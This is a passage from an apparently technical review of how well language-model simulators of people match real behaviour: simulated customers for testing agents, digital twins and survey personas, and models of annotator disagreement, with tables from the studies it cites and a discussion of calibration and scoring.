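Simulated and real customers also led to different failures. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones. They blamed the agent alone for 22 of the simulated failures and 11 of the real ones, and the user alone for 18 of the simulated failures and 28 of the real ones. A developer who studied only the simulated failures might work on the agent's execution and overlook that many real customers needed help explaining what they wanted.

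### Convincing customers and wrong success rates

*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) compares ways of making simulated customers more humanlike. The paper's method, CUE, converts a recorded conversation into a vector and then into written instructions for a language model. RealUserSim extracts a persona from real conversations, and PPol searches for a program that writes realistic personas.

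The simulators were compared with 483 of the human conversations from Zhou, Sun and colleagues. Another language model was shown a real and a simulated conversation and tried to pick the real one, as a test of how closely the two resembled each other. In the table, a score of 0 means it did no better than chance, and 0.5 means it was always right. GPT-5.4 Mini played all of these simulated customers.

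| Customer's instructions | How easily the judge detected it | Agent's success rate | Gap from people's 61% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No persona | 0.44 | 70% | 9 points |
| PPol | 0.09 | 39% | 22 points |
| RealUserSim | 0.24 | 50% | 11 points |
| CUE | 0.18 | 70% | 9 points |

The judge could barely detect that PPol's customers were simulated, but the agent succeeded far less often with them than with people. The judge almost always detected the simulated customers without a persona, yet the agent's success rate with them was much closer to its rate with people. PPol had the larger gap despite the advantage of having developed its personas on the same benchmark's tasks.

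PPol's simulated customers seem to have caused many of the extra failures. A language-model-assisted analysis attributed to the user 53% of failures with PPol, 29% of those with no persona and 21% of those with real people. These shares depend heavily on the agent and the labeling method, since Seshadri and colleagues attributed most failures with real people to the user.

Matching the overall success rate is also easier than matching the outcome of each case. Kantharuban and Mueller measured case-by-case agreement with macro-F1, which averages how well a simulator reproduces successes and how well it reproduces failures. CUE scored 0.57 with GPT-5.4 Mini, and the simulated customers without a persona scored 0.56. Randomly pairing simulated and human outcomes with the same success rates would give about 0.50. CUE's results were not forecasts, because its instructions came from the completed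 human conversations and may have contained hints about how they ended.

Human judges can also mistake simulated users for real ones. In *SWE-Together* (2026), which tests coding agents, four people tried to tell real users' sessions from simulated ones. They mistook the simulated session for the real one in 46% of judgments, close to chance.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested whether published sets of measures would detect the ten faults they had planted. The set from *SWE-Together* detected six, and the one from Zhou, Sun and colleagues detected none. No set from earlier work detected users who favored one agent, even though the favoritism changed the agents' ranks. The researchers' own set detected all ten, but they designed it and the faults around the same principles. They had also adapted the older measures to new kinds of tasks.

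### Predicting the next message or running the whole conversation

Even a perfect simulator soon produces a conversation that differs from the recorded one. One different reply from the customer leads to a different reply from the agent, and the next recorded customer message may no longer make sense. In the earlier example of a refused refund, two independent draws of the customer's reaction match 44.5% of the time. If every customer message were that unpredictable, the first five would all match less than 2% of the time. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues judge a simulated session by whether it keeps the original user's goals, constraints and manner, because the record doesn't contain that user's replies to a new agent.

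A *next-turn test* avoids the mismatch by giving the simulator the real conversation up to some point and asking only for the customer's next message. Kang and colleagues use this design because it holds the history and the other speaker's behavior fixed. It also pairs each real message with an ensemble of simulated alternatives for the same case, which rank histograms and proper scores require.

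But next-turn tests never have the simulator continue a conversation from its own earlier replies. Suppose real customers have a 10% chance of leaving after each message and simulated ones have an 8% chance. The difference is small in a single turn, but after ten messages, 65% of real customers and 57% of simulated ones will have left. The agent will therefore face more long conversations in simulation than it would with real customers. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) estimates that its best simulator's error grows by about 0.01 per turn, from 0.02 to 0.05 over a short dialogue.

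Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, ran both tests on technical-support chats from a telecommunications company. They trained several small language models on 87,677 conversations, then trained classifiers to distinguish the models' output from real conversations. An accuracy of 50% would mean a classifier could not tell the two apart.

| Simulator | Accuracy on next messages | Accuracy on whole conversations |
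| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-270M | 63.6% | 98.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 77.9% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.9% | 100% |

A whole conversation gives the classifier more clues than a single message. If it classified nine messages independently with 63.6% accuracy and took a majority vote, it would be right about 80% of the time. The 98.6% for Gemma is much higher, perhaps because of drift or faults visible only across several turns. The simulated support agent may also contribute, because the same model wrote both sides of the whole conversations and a bad support agent can make a good simulated customer look unrealistic.

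Gemma was the hardest model to detect from single messages, but Qwen was the hardest from whole conversations. Human judges found Qwen's conversations about as realistic as real ones, while the classifier identified nearly all of them as simulated. The classifier may have relied on details of wording that make no difference to a support agent, so its accuracy alone does not show that Qwen is unsuitable for testing one.

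Next-turn tests are better for locating a simulated customer's errors, but finding out whether those errors accumulate requires running whole conversations with the same agent that the real customers dealt with.

### Observed and assigned actions

A simulator can predict recorded replies accurately and still be wrong about how customers would react to a new agent. Suppose a company's phone staff offer vouchers mostly to callers who sound calm. Equal numbers of callers are calm and angry. Calm callers accept a refusal 90% of the time and angry ones 30%, whether or not they get a voucher. Staff offer one to 80% of calm callers and 20% of angry ones. (The numbers are invented.)

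Among callers offered a voucher, 78% accepted the refusal, compared with 42% of the rest. A simulator trained on transcripts that omit tone of voice would learn these two rates. Its predictions would be calibrated on new calls of the same kind, so it would pass a next-turn test. But it would predict a 78% acceptance rate for an agent that offers everyone a voucher, when the real rate would be 60%.

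The simulator has learned P(Y | h, a), the probability of response Y after history h when staff happened to take action a. Testing a new agent requires P(Y | h, do(a)), the probability when the agent is made to take action a whatever the circumstances. The two are equal if the history includes everything that influenced both the staff's choice and the caller's response. Logs from an AI agent are therefore safer to train on than logs from human staff if the simulator receives all the information the agent had. But they still cannot show how people respond to actions the agent never takes.

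In *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, Jiang and Wang (2026) audited 113 works on *social world models*, which predict how other people or agents will behave. A direct test of such forecasts had to assign an action, record a real person's response, and score a forecast made from information available before the response. In 9 works, the main evaluation measured a person's response to an assigned action, but only 2 of those also scored such a forecast. One predicted what learners would do next in an educational game, and the other predicted how much people would trust a robot after a demonstration.

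None of the 25 language-model works in the audit contained a direct test, even as a secondary experiment. Such tests may be more common elsewhere, since Jiang and Wang found both direct tests only in a later, targeted search and may have missed others. The study of 451 people recorded responses to an agent's actions, but it compared averages instead of scoring a forecast of each response.

Jiang and Wang propose a randomized experiment with a system that negotiates with one person at a time:

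1. At a turn fixed by a rule in advance, the researchers save the conversation so far and prepare two messages. One concedes an item, and the other repeats the offer with a justification.
2. Three predictors record the probability that the person will accept. One uses the conversation and the message, one uses only the conversation, and one uses only the message. The researchers fit all three on other participants.
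3. The system sends one of the two messages at random, with equal probability, and the researchers record whether the person accepts in their next reply.
4. The researchers compare Brier scores on the same responses. The full predictor has to beat both of the others.

A simulated customer could be tested this way by generating many replies to each message and using the share that accept as its forecast. In the voucher example, if a coin flip decided who got an offer, the simulator's forecasts of 78% and 42% would have an average Brier score of 0.272. Predicting 60% for everyone would score better, at 0.240, so the experiment would reveal the error that the recorded calls had hidden.

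The experiment covers only one reply. Accurate predictions also do not guarantee good decisions. In the educational game, a model that predicted learners' behavior more accurately led to a teaching policy that earned a lower reward.

### Using simulators to compare agents

Despite these errors, Zhou, Sun and colleagues defend simulators as a fast, repeatable way to compare agents. A developer can test an agent on the same simulated customers before and after every change, which would be slow and expensive with people. If a new version starts canceling the wrong orders, the developer has found a fault, even if the simulated customers are unusually polite.

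Comparing two agents requires testing both with the same simulated user. In *UserProxyBench*, changing only the simulated user produced a 15-point range in scores, so two agents' scores with different simulated users may be weak evidence of which agent is better.

A test can rank the worse agent first even when both agents face the same simulator. In the earlier example of refused refunds, an agent handled 95% of customers who accepted the refusal, 60% of those who argued and 20% of those who left. Suppose a second agent handles 90%, 80% and 60%. If every simulated customer accepts the refusal, the first agent scores 95% and the second 90%, but with the real mix of customers, the first scores 75% and the second 83%.

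It is less clear whether current simulators usually preserve the ranking of agents. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared six simulators on 351 real sessions and found that the one that best matched users' behavior was not the best at recovering a reference ranking of agents. Kantharuban and Mueller had human data for only one agent on τ-bench, so they could not test whether better agreement in success rates preserves rankings.

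Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents on a broad set of tasks with simulated users, then repeating a smaller set with human users. The smaller set should include tasks from every domain, both easy and hard. The developer should report whether the agents' ranking changes. If several simulators agree, the result is less dependent on one model or prompt, but this cannot replace the human check because most current models share habits such as excessive politeness.

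## Simulated survey respondents and digital twins

Survey answers are easier to verify than conversations because they are already numbers or choices, and a tester can ask a real person and a simulated one exactly the same question.

A *simulated respondent* is a language model that is given a description of a person, called a persona, and told to answer a survey as that person would. The description may be a line of demographic facts or a life story that another model made up. A *digital twin* is a simulated respondent for one particular person, with extensive data about them in its prompt. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, published Twin-2K-500, a dataset for building digital twins. It contains the answers of more than 2,000 Americans to over 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences.

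### The mega-study of digital twins

In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, a team led from Columbia University (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) asked the same people new questions. The team ran 19 studies on topics such as privacy, hiring algorithms and sharing news, and specified 164 outcomes in advance. According to a Scimex news release, *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, 1,784 people took part.

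Each twin's prompt contained the person's earlier questions and answers, about 128,000 characters, followed by the new survey with the answers left blank. GPT-4.1 filled in the survey. Each person and their twin saw the same version of each question, so the researchers could compare their answers directly.

They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and their twin's, divided by the length of the scale.

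| What the model received | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| The person's earlier answers | 0.748 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 |

The twins' accuracy was 0.748, but the model achieved nearly 90% of the gain over random answers without any information about the person. The difference between full twins and demographic ones was not statistically significant.

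The earlier answers improve correlation more than accuracy. For each outcome, correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers also had twins who gave higher answers. It averaged 0.197 and was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can rise while accuracy stays the same. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might both answer 3, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

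The twins estimated averages poorly. Their mean answer was typically 0.35 human standard deviations from the real mean, so averaging the answers of eight real people would do at least as well by squared error.

The twins' answers also varied too little. The standard deviation was lower across twins than across people for 154 of the 164 outcomes, and 140 of those differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The size of the gap depends on how the twins are built. In *SYN-DIGITS*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of building twins from Twin-2K-500 and found median ratios of twin to human standard deviation from 0.49 to 0.95.

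### Spread across twins and spread within one twin

The ratio of standard deviations compares the spread of answers across twins with the spread across people, using one answer from each. Asking the same twin repeatedly instead measures how uncertain the model is about that person. A set of twins can have the right amount of one kind of spread and none of the other.

The right amount of each depends on how much a profile reveals. Peng and colleagues trained a standard machine-learning model on real answers to each new question, using the same profiles. Even when it was trained on 650 people, its predictions had a correlation below 0.29 with everyone else's answers, which means the profiles explained at most about 8% of the variance.

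The table takes that 8% as given and compares four invented sets of twins. Human answers have a standard deviation (SD) of 1. The last column shows the share of real answers that fall in the lowest or highest tenth of the matching twin's repeated answers. This share should be 20%.

| Twins | SD across twins | SD of one twin's repeats | Correlation with people | Lowest and highest tenths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
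| Always give the best guess | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 | 100% |
| Draw from the correct distribution | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 20% |
| Draw once, then never change | 1.00 | 0 | 0.08 | 100% |
| All share one narrow distribution | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 44% |

The ratio of standard deviations flags the first and last sets but not the third, in which every twin is completely certain and usually wrong. Repeated answers show that the third set has no spread within a twin, but the tester has to compare the twins' answers with real people's to find out how much spread there should be.

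The second set is the only calibrated one, but it correlates with people's answers far less than the best guesses do, because random draws add noise to the model's predictions. The mega-study's average correlation of 0.197 therefore does not by itself show that the twins failed, and correcting their spread might well lower it. Consistent with this, the mega-study's correlation rose by a smaller amount, to 0.232, when the researchers set the temperature to 0, which makes a model nearly always choose its most probable answer.

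### Forty personas, one favorite answer

In *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, Özkan (2026) wrote short profiles of 2,414 real respondents from the Turkish part of the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. For each of four scenarios, he drew 40 profiles, had a language model choose one option as each person, and pooled the choices, repeating the process five times.

On average, 69% of the personas chose the most popular option. When Özkan instead asked the same model what share of the population would choose each option, it gave the top option only 36%. The most popular choice was usually the one that looked most sensible.

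Nobody asked the survey's respondents about these scenarios, so neither figure comes from people. As Özkan acknowledges, the experiment shows that the two methods disagree, but not which is closer to the truth. The 20 runs also cover only four scenarios, so the confidence interval around the 69% (61% to 76%) applies to those four and is weak evidence about others. A follow-up with 16 scenarios and 25 personas per run found the same tendency. Personas gave the same answer most often when one answer was clearly reasonable, but they also clustered on matters of taste, with 96% agreeing on a question about food.

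A comparison with a real election is more informative. Özkan removed party preference from the profiles and had the personas vote in a past Turkish election. The largest party received 88.0% of the personas' votes, compared with 42.6% in the actual election.

### Asking for the whole distribution

The method that gave 36%, *verbalized sampling*, is a possible fix. The model states a probability for every option, and the developer draws simulated answers from those probabilities. Özkan tested the method against real survey answers with three models, and the total variation distance to the human distribution fell by 7 to 10 percentage points for each.

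However, the verbalized distributions were too wide. Ordinary personas had 0.40 to 0.56 times the human standard deviation, depending on the model, while the verbalized distributions had 1.26 to 1.37 times. Narrowing the distribution without moving its mean brought the ratio down to 1.11 and slightly improved the match. To choose how much to narrow it, a developer needs questions that people have already answered.

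A simpler idea is to raise the temperature. Sampling divides the logarithm of each option's probability by the temperature, so a higher temperature flattens the distribution. Özkan tried temperatures from 0.3 to 1.3, and the ratio stayed near 0.5. One likely reason is that a model playing a persona often puts almost all the probability on one option. If it gives one option 99% and another 1%, a temperature of 1.3 changes that only to 97% and 3%.

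Other work has had more success with these settings. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, repeated nine experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order, with language models in place of people. The models mostly reproduced the effects under study but not the spread or shape of people's decisions. Tuning the temperature and related settings often narrowed the gap. These decisions are mostly numerical, which leaves more room for variation than a handful of options does. Here too, finding the best settings requires human data.

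Raising the temperature can also add randomness instead of realistic variety. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave three models the demographics and politics of respondents to American surveys. The personas' opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's, because the personas answered along party lines. Higher temperatures, instructions to be diverse and invented life stories weakened these correlations, but mainly by making each persona answer more randomly. With one of the models, these changes left personas only 33% to 59% as consistent as real people who answered the same questions ten days apart.

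Their alternative gives each persona random traits that stay fixed, such as an interest in politics, a set of values and a few issues on which the person departs from their party. With the same model, these personas reached 95% of human consistency. Their opinions on unrelated issues were 1.10 times as correlated as people's, while a comparison of two groups of people gave a ratio of 1.06. Before any repair, the most recent of the three models tested, GPT-6.1-Sol, performed worst, with members of the same simulated party varying only 41% as much as real ones. Unlike the other two models, it answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made its answers more alike.

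Fan and colleagues improve twins' predictions without changing the prompt. To predict how people will rate a new film, their method fits a formula that predicts the twins' ratings of that film from the twins' ratings of other films. It then applies that formula to people's real ratings of the other films. Across 250 films, this raised the average correlation with real ratings from 0.35 to 0.52 without using anyone's real rating of the film being predicted. The method gives a single best guess for each person, like the first row of the earlier table, so a simulator would still need a distribution around it.

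### SimBench

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tested 45 language models on *SIMBENCH*, which combines 20 datasets of human answers from more than 130 countries. The datasets include moral dilemmas, economic choices, personality tests and opinion polls.

For each question, the model predicts the distribution of answers in a group described in the prompt. In one part of the benchmark, with 7,167 test cases, the group is all participants in the dataset. In the other, with 6,343, it is people who share one characteristic, such as an age range. Models trained to follow instructions state a percentage for each option. For other models, the researchers read the probabilities directly.

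The score has the same form as the skill scores described earlier, with an even split between the options as the reference:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people / even split's distance from people)

The researchers measure distance as total variation distance and average the denominator over each dataset. Suppose people split 70/30 on a question, so an even split is 0.20 away, which is also the average for that dataset. A model that predicts 82/18 is 0.12 away and scores 40, while one that predicts 90/10 is 0.20 away and scores 0.

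The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero, which is worse than predicting an even split. Hu and colleagues write that the best model's predictions are closer to an even split than to people's answers, but the score does not imply this. In the example, the model that scores 40 is 0.12 from people's answers and 0.32 from the even split.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and scores rose steadily with model size, so current models may do better. Longer reasoning before answering did not improve scores. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions on questions where people mostly agree but worsened them on questions that divide people, where the spread of a simulator's answers matters most.

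SimBench tests whether a model can describe a population. A model could do that well and still produce personas who all choose the same option, as Özkan's personas did, so a developer who plans to use individual personas needs to test them separately.

### Memorized survey results

A model may match a published survey because its training data contained the results. Such a match is weak evidence of how well the model will predict answers to a new question.

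Two of the mega-study's experiments tested whether people tend to stick with whichever option is preselected. In a famous version about organ donation, the twins showed a strong effect, but the real participants showed none. In a less familiar version about green electricity, only the real participants showed the effect. The twins apparently reproduced the published result instead of these participants' behavior.

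Few of the human answers can have leaked into the twins, because Peng and colleagues collected them between April and June 2025 and used a version of GPT-4.1 dated April 14 of that year. Testing a model on answers collected after it was trained is the safest design, but it requires new data for each generation of models.

Özkan looked for memorization in several ways. In the election test, the verbalized distribution was within 5.1 percentage points of the official result, while survey respondents' reports of their votes were off by 9.5 points. He treats the model's closer match as recall, because the result was well known before its training ended.

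He also checked whether one model's answers about Turkish opinion responded to relevant information. The model predicted opinion less accurately for subgroups than for the country as a whole. A change to the prompt that should have affected opinion moved the average answer by 1.13 points on a ten-point scale, but an irrelevant change moved it by 1.49. Without the irrelevant change as a control, the 1.13-point shift would have looked like reasoning. This test used only a few prompts, so the exact numbers mean little.

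He got a more favorable result in another test, where he used profiles built from five of each person's survey answers to predict ten others. These profiles beat demographic ones by about 3 points out of 100 on two models. Memorized national results can't explain that gain, since they would have helped both kinds of profile equally.

Hu and colleagues argue that contamination is a limited problem for SimBench because models have to predict whole distributions. This argument is weaker for polls with published percentages, because those percentages are what the models have to predict.

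### Rank histograms for people and their twins

The mega-study already pairs people with twins, and its data and code are public. To draw rank histograms, a tester mainly needs more answers from each twin:

1. Choose one outcome, such as willingness to share a headline, and take everyone who answered that question. The study of news headlines had 1,003 participants.
2. Run each twin 19 times in separate requests, with the version of the question that the person saw. Peng and colleagues found that a 13,000-character summary of a person worked about as well as the full answers, which would make this much cheaper.
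3. Rank the person's answer among the 19, with ties broken at random, and plot the ranks.
4. Repeat for other outcomes, with a separate chart for each.

Ties will be common on short scales and will partly hide a lack of spread. Suppose every twin answers 4 all 19 times, while 40% of people answer 4, 30% answer lower and 30% answer higher. Those who answer 4 are scattered evenly over the 20 ranks, with 2% of all people in each. The two end ranks then hold 32% each, so the lack of spread is still obvious.

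Separate charts matter because the twins' averages were often wrong, and opposite biases can cancel in a pooled chart. Charting people with more and less education separately is also useful, since the twins were less accurate for people with less education.

The charts are a weak test of whether each twin resembles its own person. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, point out that randomly reassigning simulated answers among people leaves their overall distribution unchanged, as with the swapped callers earlier. With calibrated twins whose profiles explain 8% of the variance, this would raise the share of people in the two end tenths only from 20% to 24%. A more direct test calculates the fair CRPS for each person twice, once with their own twin and once with the twin of someone else who saw the same question. If the scores are the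 same on average, the personal data did not improve the predictions.

Asking each person the same question twice would show how much better the twins could become. Suppose answers have a variance of 1, of which 0.08 comes from things in the profile, 0.62 from stable differences between people that the profile omits, and 0.30 from people changing their answers. If a calibrated twin answers repeatedly, its average answer has a mean squared error of 0.92. Multiplying the errors of that average answer on a person's two answers, as described earlier, gives 0.62 on average. Richer profiles could remove that part of the error, but not the remaining 0.30.

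Second answers also matter when simulating a survey that questions the same people twice. A calibrated twin that draws the second answer without using the first would change its answers far too often, with a correlation of 0.08 between the two, compared with 0.70 for people. A rank histogram of the change from the first answer to the second would reveal this, but separate histograms for the two surveys would not. Only about 2.5% of people would fall in the top and bottom tenths combined, compared with the 20% expected if the twin's changes were calibrated.

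## Models of how annotators disagree

A model of annotators can predict how a group will split on an item or which label a specific person will give. Correct predictions for every individual also give the correct split, but the split doesn't show who chose which label. If two of four annotators find a reply sarcastic, a model can predict the 50/50 split exactly without being able to predict which two they were.

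### The two tasks of LeWiDi-2025

The competition run by Leonardelli and colleagues covers both problems. Predicting the split is Task A, and predicting a particular annotator's label is Task B. There are four datasets:

| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Labels per item | What annotators judged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarcasm | 7,036 | 872 | 4 to 6 | How sarcastic a reply is, from 1 to 6 |
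| Irony | 18,778 | 506 | about 5 | Whether a reply is ironic (nine languages) |
| Paraphrase | 500 | 4 | 4 | How close two questions are, from −5 to 5 |
| Inference | 500 | 4 | about 4 | Whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or neither |

For irony and inference, the Task A score is the *Manhattan distance*, the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and observed shares, which is twice the total variation distance. For the two rating scales, it is the *Wasserstein distance*, which also accounts for how far along the scale probability must move to turn the predicted distribution into the observed one. If all four annotators answer 4, predicting 5 gives a distance of 1 and predicting 1 gives a distance of 3. Task B uses the error rate or, for ratings, the average distance between the predicted and actual rating as a share of the scale.

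Fifteen teams submitted predictions. The table compares two of the best systems with a baseline that gives every item the most frequent answer from the training data. Lower scores are better.

| Dataset | Task A: baseline | Opt-ICL | twinhter | Task B: baseline | Opt-ICL | twinhter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarcasm | 1.170 | 0.746 | 0.835 | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.228 |
| Irony | 0.518 | 0.422 | 0.447 | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.319 |
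| Paraphrase | 3.231 | 1.200 | 0.983 | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.080 |
| Inference | 0.595 | 0.449 | 0.233 | 0.345 | 0.270 | 0.124 |

Opt-ICL, which shows a language model each annotator's earlier labels, ranked first overall in both tasks. The smaller twinhter model did better on the two datasets with only four annotators. The three top-ranked systems solved Task A by predicting individual annotators' labels and adding them up. Predicting individual labels was hardest on the irony data, where only Opt-ICL significantly beat the baseline.

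*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the runner-up system, which gives a language model ten of the annotator's earlier labels. The models picked up personal habits, such as one annotator's tendency to give a rating of 0. But they often predicted unanimity on seemingly straightforward items that annotators disagreed about. For example, someone replied "How old are you?" to a nostalgic post about old Indian coins, and more than half of the annotators considered the reply ironic.

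Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the results don't measure how well these systems would predict new annotators' annotations.

### Estimating a split from a few labels

LeWiDi uses the observed shares as the target, but four or five labels only roughly indicate how a larger group would split. Suppose 70% of all potential annotators would call a reply ironic, and three of them label it. The chance that all three say yes is 0.7³, or 34.3%. The chance is 44.1% for exactly two, 18.9% for one, and 2.7% for none. The labels are therefore unanimous in 37% of cases, even though the larger group is split 70 to 30, and the majority label differs from the larger group's in about 22%.

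| Labels on the item | Standard deviation of the observed share | Unanimous | Majority label is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 26 points | 37% | 22% |
| 5 | 20 points | 17% | 16% |
| 10 | 14 points | 3% | 10% |
| 20 | 10 points | 0.1% | 3% |

Small samples also make annotators appear to agree more than they do. If p is the true share of yes answers, the variance of a single label is p(1 − p), here 0.21. Applying the same formula to the observed share from n labels gives, on average, only (1 − 1/n) times the true variance, or 0.14 with three labels. With at least two labels, multiplying the estimate by n/(n − 1) corrects this bias on average.

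Because of this noise, even a perfect model would average a Manhattan distance of 0.35 on LeWiDi's irony items if every item had a true split of 70/30 and five labels. The real items have a mixture of splits, so the best possible score is unknown, but Opt-ICL's 0.422 is probably much closer to it than it looks.

Like absolute error, Manhattan distance is not a proper score. Suppose 90% of people would say yes and five of them label the item. All five say yes 59% of the time, so a model that predicts 100% has an average distance of 0.20, while one that correctly predicts 90% has 0.24. With five labels, Manhattan distance rewards predicting unanimity whenever the true share is above about 87%. The PromotionGo team trained its system to minimize this distance and tied for first place in Task A on irony. This was sensible for the competition, but it may have made the system overconfident.

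### How many annotators each item needs

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) measures how much a model gains from extra labels. It uses 3,113 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For each training pair, Kohli picked N annotators at random and trained models on the share who gave each answer. Kohli then compared the models' predictions for 467 other pairs with the answers of all 100 people.

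The study used two main measures, KL divergence from the human distributions and *entropy correlation*, which shows whether the model is most uncertain about the items that divide people most. (Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and highest when the labels split evenly.)

| Labels per training item | KL divergence | Share of possible gain | Entropy correlation | Share of possible gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
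| Majority label only | 0.232 | 0% | 0.482 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.154 | 81% | 0.569 | 51% |
| 10 | 0.144 | 91% | 0.608 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.140 | 94% | 0.633 | 89% |
| 50 | 0.137 | 98% | 0.648 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.135 | 100% | 0.652 | 100% |

KL divergence levels off near 10 annotators, while entropy correlation needs about 20 to 50. Kohli's explanation is that KL divergence depends mostly on the share of the most popular label, which a few annotators can estimate, while entropy also depends on the rarer labels. Safety ratings of chatbot conversations showed a similar pattern, with three labels giving 90% of the gain in KL divergence and 62% of the gain in entropy correlation.

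*Label smoothing* is a cheaper alternative to collecting extra labels. It takes the majority label and spreads a fixed amount of probability over all the options. This brought predictions closer to the human distributions on average, but it treats every item alike. In Kohli's main comparison, the entropy correlation stayed between 0.45 and 0.49 whatever the amount of smoothing, compared with 0.64 for training on the real label shares.

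These numbers are for training a model, which can pool similar items. Estimating the split on one particular item takes more labels. The entropy of three labels correlated at only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100, while a model trained on three labels per item reached 0.57 on items it had no labels for. *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference* (2017) found that 15 or 20 labels per item gave a close estimate of the full crowd's split.

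Kohli's thresholds may also be slightly optimistic, because the validation data used to decide when to stop training always had all 100 labels. The study held the items fixed, so it doesn't show whether a developer with a budget for 10,000 labels should label 1,000 items ten times each or 10,000 items once.

### One random label, but not the majority label

Proper scores need only one outcome per case, as explained earlier, so one label per item is enough to compare models if it comes from a randomly chosen annotator. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, give the short proof for the logarithmic score. If people choose label k with probability pₖ and the model predicts qₖ, the score on a random label y averages

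E[−log q_y] = −Σ pₖ log qₖ,

which is exactly the score against the full split. Nobody has to assume that the label is correct.

This argument fails for majority labels because a majority label is not a random draw from the annotators. The best-scoring prediction becomes the probability that the majority says yes. For an item that 70% of annotators would label yes, that probability is 78% with three annotators, 84% with five and 97% with twenty. Taking the majority of more labels therefore makes the target more overconfident. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) derives the same effect theoretically, predicting that models trained on majority votes become less calibrated as the number of labels per item grows.

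Adjusting a model to fit majority labels can appear to improve its calibration while making it worse. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, built an artificial dataset in which one group of items had a 70/30 split and the rest were clear. They then applied a standard correction that adjusts a model's temperature to fit the majority labels. The calibration error fell from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against majority labels, but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against random labels. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) had already argued in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that the majority is the wrong reference for items on which annotators disagree.

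Accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a model predicts disagreement among annotators. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), training on the full distribution of annotators' labels instead of the majority label reduced KL divergence by an average of 32% across three datasets, but improved accuracy on only one of them.

An existing model can be improved without retraining. Tao and colleagues found that adjusting the temperature with one random label per item worked as well as using the full label distributions. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) studied ratings of how severe cyberbullying comments were, where all five annotators agreed only 4.1% of the time. On this dataset and two others, recalibrating a model trained on majority labels gave most of the benefit of predicting how annotators split, and retraining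 on the label distributions added a little more.

Training a whole model on one label per item is riskier because a flexible model can memorize the labels. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh avoided this by drawing a new label for each photograph on every pass through the data. The logarithmic score was 0.505, about the same as the 0.510 from training on the full shares and much better than the 0.728 from majority labels. When they kept each label for 50 passes before drawing another, the score worsened from 0.503 to 0.669. Drawing new labels requires that several people have labeled each item.

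Predicting the split among annotators also has a limit that better labels cannot remove, because a single distribution per item cannot fit two groups that judge the item differently. In data on irony, Bisharat and colleagues found that a model that predicted the split matched both men's and women's judgments better than one that predicted the majority judgment, but the gap in performance between the two groups did not shrink.

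### Reasoning models and disagreement

A language model can estimate disagreement without any labels for the task. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning improves these estimates. Models predicted the proportion of annotators who would give a positive label in three tasks: detecting hate speech, recognizing emotions, and judging which chatbot responses people find more helpful. The emotion task consisted of three yes-or-no questions, so there were five datasets in all.

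The researchers compared ordinary chat models that answered directly, the same models told to reason step by step, and models from the DeepSeek-R1 series. The R1 models' long reasoning comes from training with *verifiable rewards*, in which a model practices on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math and coding problems. Each group included models ranging from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters.

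On items that divided annotators, the R1 models beat their ordinary counterparts in only 9 of 50 comparisons. The table shows the average distance between the predicted and actual shares of positive labels on these items when the prompt contained no examples, so lower values are better.

| Model | Hate speech | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Ambiguous emotion | Chatbot preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
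| Ordinary, direct answer | 0.233 | 0.294 | 0.279 | 0.223 | 0.272 |
| Ordinary, step by step | 0.207 | 0.237 | 0.217 | 0.193 | 0.202 |
| R1 series | 0.222 | 0.260 | 0.261 | 0.246 | 0.240 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped the ordinary models on all five datasets, so reasoning itself does not seem to be the problem. The R1 models did worse than the ordinary models with step-by-step reasoning on all five datasets, but better than direct answers on four. When the prompt included examples, the R1 models did worst of all on four of the five. Making them think for longer rarely brought a significant improvement.

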